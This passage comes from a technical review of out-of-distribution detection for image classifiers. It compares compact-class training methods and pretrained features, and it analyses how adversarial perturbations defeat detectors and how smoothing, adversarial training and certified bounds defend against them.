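for the correct class, with $t=0.1$. With 100 classes, an image exactly at its prototype $\mu_c$ gets a probability of 99.6%. At an angle of 60 degrees from it, the probability is at most about 61%, so the loss keeps pulling the image in.

Zou and colleagues justify compact, well-separated classes with a theorem that the false positive rate is proportional to the average distance within classes divided by the average distance between them. This cannot be true for every kind of OOD input. If the toy network outputs only the sign of $x_1$, the distance within classes is zero, so the formula gives a false positive rate of zero. But the detector accepts the OOD input (1, 1000), because it maps exactly to a prototype. The argument depends on OOD features falling between classes, and compact training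 provides neither the smoothness nor the sensitivity to ensure that.

It still works well in Zou and colleagues' experiments. The table shows results for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, averaged over five OOD datasets of house numbers, scenes and textures.

| Training | Score | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Softmax confidence | 83.6% | 0.753 |
| Cross-entropy | Mahalanobis | 80.2% | 0.795 |
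| Supervised contrastive | Mahalanobis | 62.3% | 0.866 |
| Supervised contrastive | KNN | 62.2% | 0.864 |
| CIDER | Mahalanobis | 49.4% | 0.880 |
| CIDER | KNN | 48.9% | 0.874 |
| DHE | Mahalanobis | 44.6% | 0.890 |
| DHE | KNN | 43.5% | 0.878 |

Adding unsupervised contrastive training to cross-entropy gave a false positive rate of 59.6% and an AUROC of 0.842. DHE's advantage over CIDER is clearer in the false positive rate than in the AUROC. DHE also trains faster than CIDER, taking 50 seconds per epoch compared with 131, while cross-entropy takes 41.

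Normalisation may explain part of the gain over cross-entropy. In Kim and Yoon's tests on CIFAR-100, normalising the features of an ordinary ResNet-18 without retraining cut the Mahalanobis false positive rate from 91% to 70% and raised the AUROC from 0.669 to 0.828.

CIDER's results also vary greatly between papers. *Pseudo-label Induced Subspace Representation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Al Azad, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2025) reports an AUROC of only 0.781 for CIDER with CIFAR-10 as ID, below softmax confidence at 0.918. The contrastive Mahalanobis method SSD+ scored 0.758, and KNN+, which pairs contrastive training with KNN, scored 0.962. Al Azad and colleagues were testing a rival method, and CIFAR-10 is usually the easier dataset, so these figures may reflect how the baselines were trained more than the effect of compact classes.

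Two experiments isolate the effect of the training loss more directly, with conflicting results. *CASE* (Feng, Jin and Wang, 2024) combined a loss that pulls images towards learned class centres with one that pushes the centres apart. When both networks were scored with ODIN, this cut the false positive rate on CIFAR-100 by 29.8 percentage points compared with cross-entropy and raised the AUROC by 0.106. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) added CenterLoss, which only pulls images towards their class centres, to cross-entropy training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose, but the average AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.937.

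Ray argues that overly tight clusters reduce the margins between classes and distort the covariance matrix. CASE also separates the centres, which could explain why it helped, but the two studies also used different scores and datasets. The drop Ray reports is small. Ray's detector also includes a component trained on 5,000 SVHN images and is tested partly on the rest, so the SVHN part of the average does not measure performance on an unseen source.

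The best way to place the centres is also unsettled. Feng and colleagues found that the false positive rate on CIFAR-100 was 5.1 points lower with learned centres than with evenly spaced fixed ones, but Zou and colleagues attribute DHE's advantage over CIDER to fixing the best arrangement in advance.

### Are pretrained features enough?

Large pretrained networks may ease the conflict between compact classes and sensitivity. They learn from far more varied images than a CIFAR-10 classifier does, so their features can separate many objects that CIFAR-10 has no labels for. In 2025, Khanna and colleagues used DINOv2 features to obtain an AUROC of 0.983 on near OOD images for CIFAR-10, without a Lipschitz constraint. DDU had scored 0.91 on similar tests with spectral normalisation but no pretraining.

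This comparison favours the pretrained network, which has very probably learned from photographs of the objects that the test counts as OOD because they are absent from CIFAR-10. Results are worse when the new classes are more specialised. In 2025 tests by Yang and colleagues, DINOv2 features missed most new classes within a single domain. In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues' best image-and-text network accepted as known about half of the unknown objects among ImageNet's own images, even when given a list of likely names.

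Fine-tuning changes the features again, and so changes which detector works best. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that fine-tuned vision transformers were much less collapsed than VGG-13 networks trained from scratch. Yet distance to the nearest centroid was rarely among the best scores for the transformers, even after normalisation. The best scores often measured how badly a few main directions of the training features could reconstruct a new feature vector. These scores need no decoder because they do not reconstruct the image.

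Pretraining does not bound how much the network stretches or shrinks distances, and none of these image experiments tested whether adding spectral normalisation to a pretrained network still helps. The closest test is on text, where normalising one layer of a pretrained BERT improved Liu and colleagues' Gaussian process model on dialogue requests. But Ren and colleagues reached a similar AUROC on dialogue requests with a fine-tuned BERT and ordinary Mahalanobis distance, without normalising any weights.

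## Does smoothness protect the detector from deliberate manipulation?

None of the tests so far used OOD images designed to get past a detector. An attacker with access to the network can alter an image slightly so that its features cross the detector's threshold. Smoothness limits how far a small alteration can move the features, so it should help against such attacks even though it does not prevent feature collapse.

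### Crossing the threshold on purpose

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, use traffic signs to illustrate two kinds of attack. An attacker can alter a picture of a mailbox until the detector accepts it, and the classifier may then call it a stop sign. An attacker can also alter a picture of a real stop sign until the detector rejects it, so that a self-driving car does not act on the sign.

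Both attacks follow the gradient of the detector's score with respect to the pixels. The attacker changes each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction moves the score as intended. Researchers usually give $\varepsilon$ in units of 1/255, one brightness level in an ordinary digital image. The standard method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

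Tiny changes to many pixels add up when they all move the score in the same direction. Suppose the score of a CIFAR-10 image changes by 0.036 per unit of change in each of its 3,072 values. An attacker who changes every value by 4/255, choosing whether to raise or lower each one so that the effects add, moves the score by $3072\times0.036\times4/255\approx1.7$. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.03.

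### The safe radius

Let $s(x)$ be the detector's score and $m$ its distance from the threshold. If the score has a Lipschitz constant of $L$, then for any change $\delta$ to the image

$$|s(x+\delta)-s(x)|\le L\,\|\delta\|.$$

If $\|\delta\|<m/L$, the score moves by less than $m$ and stays on the same side of the threshold, so the verdict does not change, whichever method the attacker uses to find $\delta$.

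For a detector that uses Euclidean distance to the nearest centroid, $L$ is at most the feature map's own constant $K_U$. By the triangle inequality, the distance to any centroid $\mu_c$ changes by no more than the features move:

$$\big|\,\|h(x+\delta)-\mu_c\|-\|h(x)-\mu_c\|\,\big|\le\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|\le K_U\|\delta\|.$$

The smallest of several distances can't change by more than the largest change in any of them, so the bound also holds for the distance to the nearest centroid.

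Mahalanobis distance is the length of $\Sigma^{-1/2}(h(x)-\mu_c)$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ stretches a vector by up to $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, so the constant $K_U$ becomes $K_U/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$. The new constant applies to the distance, not its square, but taking the square root of both the score and the threshold doesn't change any of the detector's decisions.

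The table gives the safe radius for a margin of 2. The last column gives the change per value when that radius is spread evenly over all the values of a CIFAR-10 image.

| Distance | $K_U$ | $\lambda_{\min}$ | $L$ | Safe radius | Brightness levels per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 2 | – | 2 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Euclidean | 50 | – | 50 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

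A small $K_U$ is not enough by itself, because shrinking all the features reduces $K_U$ and every Euclidean margin in the same proportion, leaving the safe radius unchanged. With Mahalanobis distance, a single direction in which training features hardly vary can also set the constant for the whole score. If $K_U=2$ and $\lambda_{\min}=0.0001$, the constant is 200, and a margin of 2 protects only a radius of 0.01. Adding jitter to the covariance matrix raises its smallest eigenvalue, which lowers the constant but makes the detector less responsive to OOD inputs that deviate in the low-variance direction.

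The calculation also needs a value for $K_U$, and the layer-by-layer bounds from spectral normalisation are usually too loose to be useful. For ten residual blocks with $\alpha=0.9$, the upper bound is 613, which would guarantee a radius of only 0.003.

None of this helps with an OOD input that has already collapsed onto a centroid, because the safe radius preserves the detector's verdict whether or not it is correct. If an image of a house number maps exactly to the frog centroid and the threshold is 2, the detector accepts it with a margin of 2. With $K_U=2$, the same calculation guarantees that the detector also accepts every image within a distance of 1 from that image.

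### Attackers who know about the detector

Lee and colleagues also presented their 2018 Mahalanobis detector as a defence against adversarial images. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it separated images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.822 for the best earlier method. The detector had learned its layer weights from examples of the same attack. When it learned them from a simpler attack, the AUROC fell only slightly on Carlini–Wagner, to 0.939, but dropped from 0.916 to 0.781 on another attack, DeepFool.

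These attacks targeted only the classifier. Lee and colleagues also tried to attack the detector by generating images that minimised the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class. The images looked like random noise, and the classifier assigned them to that class. The detector still distinguished these images from real test images better than competing detectors did, which Lee and colleagues took as evidence of robustness. But their attack did not account for the perturbation that the detector applies before scoring, and they found that this step particularly helped detect the generated images.

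Later attacks on the detector itself were much more successful. Chen and colleagues found that a ten-step attack with changes of 1/255 could make softmax confidence, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector fail badly. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), a small change to a CIFAR-100 image raised its Mahalanobis score from about 1,000, typical for ID images, to about 2,800, well inside the OOD range. The network was a large vision transformer, then among the best at near-OOD detection. Combining several detectors and using relative Mahalanobis distance helped most against these attacks.

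Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made large, visible changes to images that left them unrecognisable, yet the classifier still assigned their original labels. A Mahalanobis detector flagged all of these images, but when Borji adapted the attack to account for the detector, the images evaded it and still kept their labels. The safe radius gives no protection against changes this large.

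The low-variance directions may explain both the early success and the later failures. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reran the 2018 experiments with a version of the distance that ignores classes. Leaving out the nine highest-variance directions barely changed the results, and for the Carlini–Wagner attack on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet the AUROC rose from 0.823 to 0.839. Much of the evidence of tampering therefore lies in the remaining directions. An attack that ignores the detector disturbs them by accident, but because the distance divides by their small spread, an attacker who knows about the detector can also use them to change the score easily.

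It is also doubtful whether an OOD detector should flag attacks on the classifier. Chen and colleagues argue that a slightly altered stop sign is still a stop sign and therefore still ID. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 post hoc detectors on images altered to fool the classifier in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*. They rated only the plain and relative Mahalanobis scores as even partly robust, although the attacks did not target the detectors.

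### Penalising the gradient of the score

*Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues, 2024) introduces GReg, which trains a network to keep the detector's score steady around each training image. The score is the energy, $S(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, which is low when at least one logit $f_k(x)$ is large. One loss term pushes the energy of ID images down and that of a separate collection of outliers up, and another penalises $\|\nabla_x S(x)\|$.

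Unlike DUQ's two-sided penalty, the gradient penalty pushes the gradient towards zero, and it acts around outliers as well as in-distribution images. It applies only to images whose energy is already on the correct side of a set limit, because if the network scores an outlier as familiar, nearby images should not be pushed towards the same score.

Sharifi and colleagues justify the penalty with the safe-radius argument. In a ReLU network, the score's gradient at a given image bounds the effect of small changes to that image only while the same units stay active. Nobody knows how far from the image this holds, so a small gradient suggests robustness but doesn't certify any particular radius.

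With a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to energy training cut the false positive rate from 11.3% to 7.9%. On CIFAR-100, the rate fell from 64.4% to 56.3%. In a test with ten ImageNet classes as in-distribution data, the rate rose from 45.2% to 47.3%, although the AUROC improved from 0.886 to 0.901. A version that also selects the most informative outliers lowered the rate to 35.1%.

Energy training with outliers lowered a Wide ResNet's classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 88.2%. Adding the gradient penalty raised it to 89.6%, so the penalty did not cause the loss. Selecting outliers lowered accuracy to 83.1%. All these results are for unaltered images, so they show that a smoother score can improve ordinary detection, but they don't measure how well it withstands an attack.

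### Training on attacks

Adversarial training teaches a network to respond correctly to inputs altered to fool it. Chen and colleagues apply it to detection in a method called ALOE. At each training step, they alter ID images to make the correct label less probable and outliers to make the network more confident, then train the network to resist both changes. Under attack, ALOE improved AUROC over earlier methods by up to 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 46.6% on CIFAR-100, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

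Altering only the ID images worked less well, and so did combining altered ID images with unaltered outliers. *HALO* (2025) also concludes that the network has to be trained on attacks on both ID data and outliers, using a two-dimensional example with two ID classes and two groups of outliers. In this example, a model could in principle classify and detect every point correctly under attack, but standard adversarial training of the classifier did not achieve this. As with any method trained on outliers, the network's protection may be weaker for inputs unlike those used in training.

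### Scoring noisy copies

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) introduces ROSS, a detector that smooths the score and leaves the network unchanged. ROSS scores 25 copies of an image, each with random noise added, and takes the median, which should reduce the influence of a single carefully chosen change. It also measures how much the scores vary between copies and rates images as more familiar if their scores are both high and stable, on the theory that scores fluctuate more around OOD images.

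On CIFAR-10, attacks that disguise OOD images as ID reduced the AUROC of GEN, the entropy-based score, to 0.569 at $\varepsilon=2/255$ and 0.035 at 8/255. At 8/255, almost every disguised image scored as more ID-like than a typical ID image. The table shows ROSS's results with GEN as its underlying score at different noise levels, averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Noise (standard deviation) | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
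|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.557 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.788 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.577 | 0.572 | 0.505 |

More noise gives more protection up to a point, but it worsens ordinary detection. At the recommended level of 0.1, the AUROC without an attack is 0.065 lower than with the least noise, and the false positive rate rises from 32% to 46%. Even at that level, an attack of 8/255 brings detection close to chance. With the most noise, the detector hardly works on unaltered images, so an attack can make it only slightly worse.

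ROSS is about equally resistant to attacks that make ID images look OOD and attacks that make OOD images look ID. At 8/255, its AUROC was 0.569 under the first and 0.543 under the second. Detectors that perturb the image in one chosen direction before scoring it, such as ODIN, can be more vulnerable to one kind of attack than the other.

Most of these attacks targeted the underlying score and not ROSS as a whole. When Stoica and colleagues attacked ROSS directly at 4/255, using five noisy copies, the AUROC was about 0.03 higher than under the ordinary attack. They count this as evidence of robustness, but an attacker who knows the whole detector can always fall back on the ordinary attack, so the higher AUROC means that the direct attack failed to find the most damaging change. A better direct attack might lower the AUROC further than the table shows.

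### What certified detectors guarantee

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use a Lipschitz constant to prove that a detector catches every small change that alters the classifier's label. Suppose a change of length at most $\varepsilon$ moves an image from class A to class B. Before the change, B's logit was no higher than A's. The difference between two logits can grow by at most $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the whole classifier. On the altered image, the gap $q$ between the highest logit and the next highest therefore satisfies

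$$q\le\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon.$$

A detector that rejects every image with a gap this small catches all such attacks, but it also rejects every unaltered image that lies near a class boundary. The table shows how often unaltered images were rejected on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network whose construction guarantees $L=1$.

| Certified radius $\varepsilon$ | Brightness levels per value | Unaltered images rejected |
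|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 4.6 | 95.0% |

An attack that changes every value by 8/255 has a length of 1.74, so even the last row does not cover it. Zhang and colleagues report that their rule rejects far fewer images than a rule that flags images whose certified robustness radius is below $\varepsilon$, which rejected 59% at a radius of 0.3. The certified radius is $q/(\sqrt2L)$, so the two rules are identical for the same network and constants. The reported advantage must come from a difference in how the experiments applied them.

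Ordinary pretrained networks have no useful global smoothness constant, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local one around each image. With a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and a radius of 0.1, one version of their detector caught every successful attack tested but also rejected 30% of unaltered images. The proof guaranteed detection for 75% of the attacks. Checking its condition requires the original image, which is unavailable in deployment, so nobody can tell there which rejections are certified. At a radius of 0.5, the detector rejected 94% of unaltered images, but adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32%.

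This guarantee concerns attacks on the classifier's label, not OOD detection. It doesn't apply to an unaltered image of a house number, which no attacker made by changing a CIFAR-10 image. If the classifier confidently calls that image a frog, the gap is large and the detector accepts it.

An OOD detector's certificate can also be limited to one kind of error. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests an attack on WARDEN, a detector that updates itself during use and has a certified limit on false alarms. The attack moved the features of each OOD input towards those of the nearest ID example. False alarms stayed within the limit, averaging 5.8% without the attack and 4.5% under its strongest version. But the share of OOD inputs caught fell from 61.5% to 21.6% when the attack moved the features a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% at three quarters. The test altered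 features directly, without finding images that would produce them. In a network with $K_U=2$, moving the features a distance of 10 would require changing the image by at least 5.
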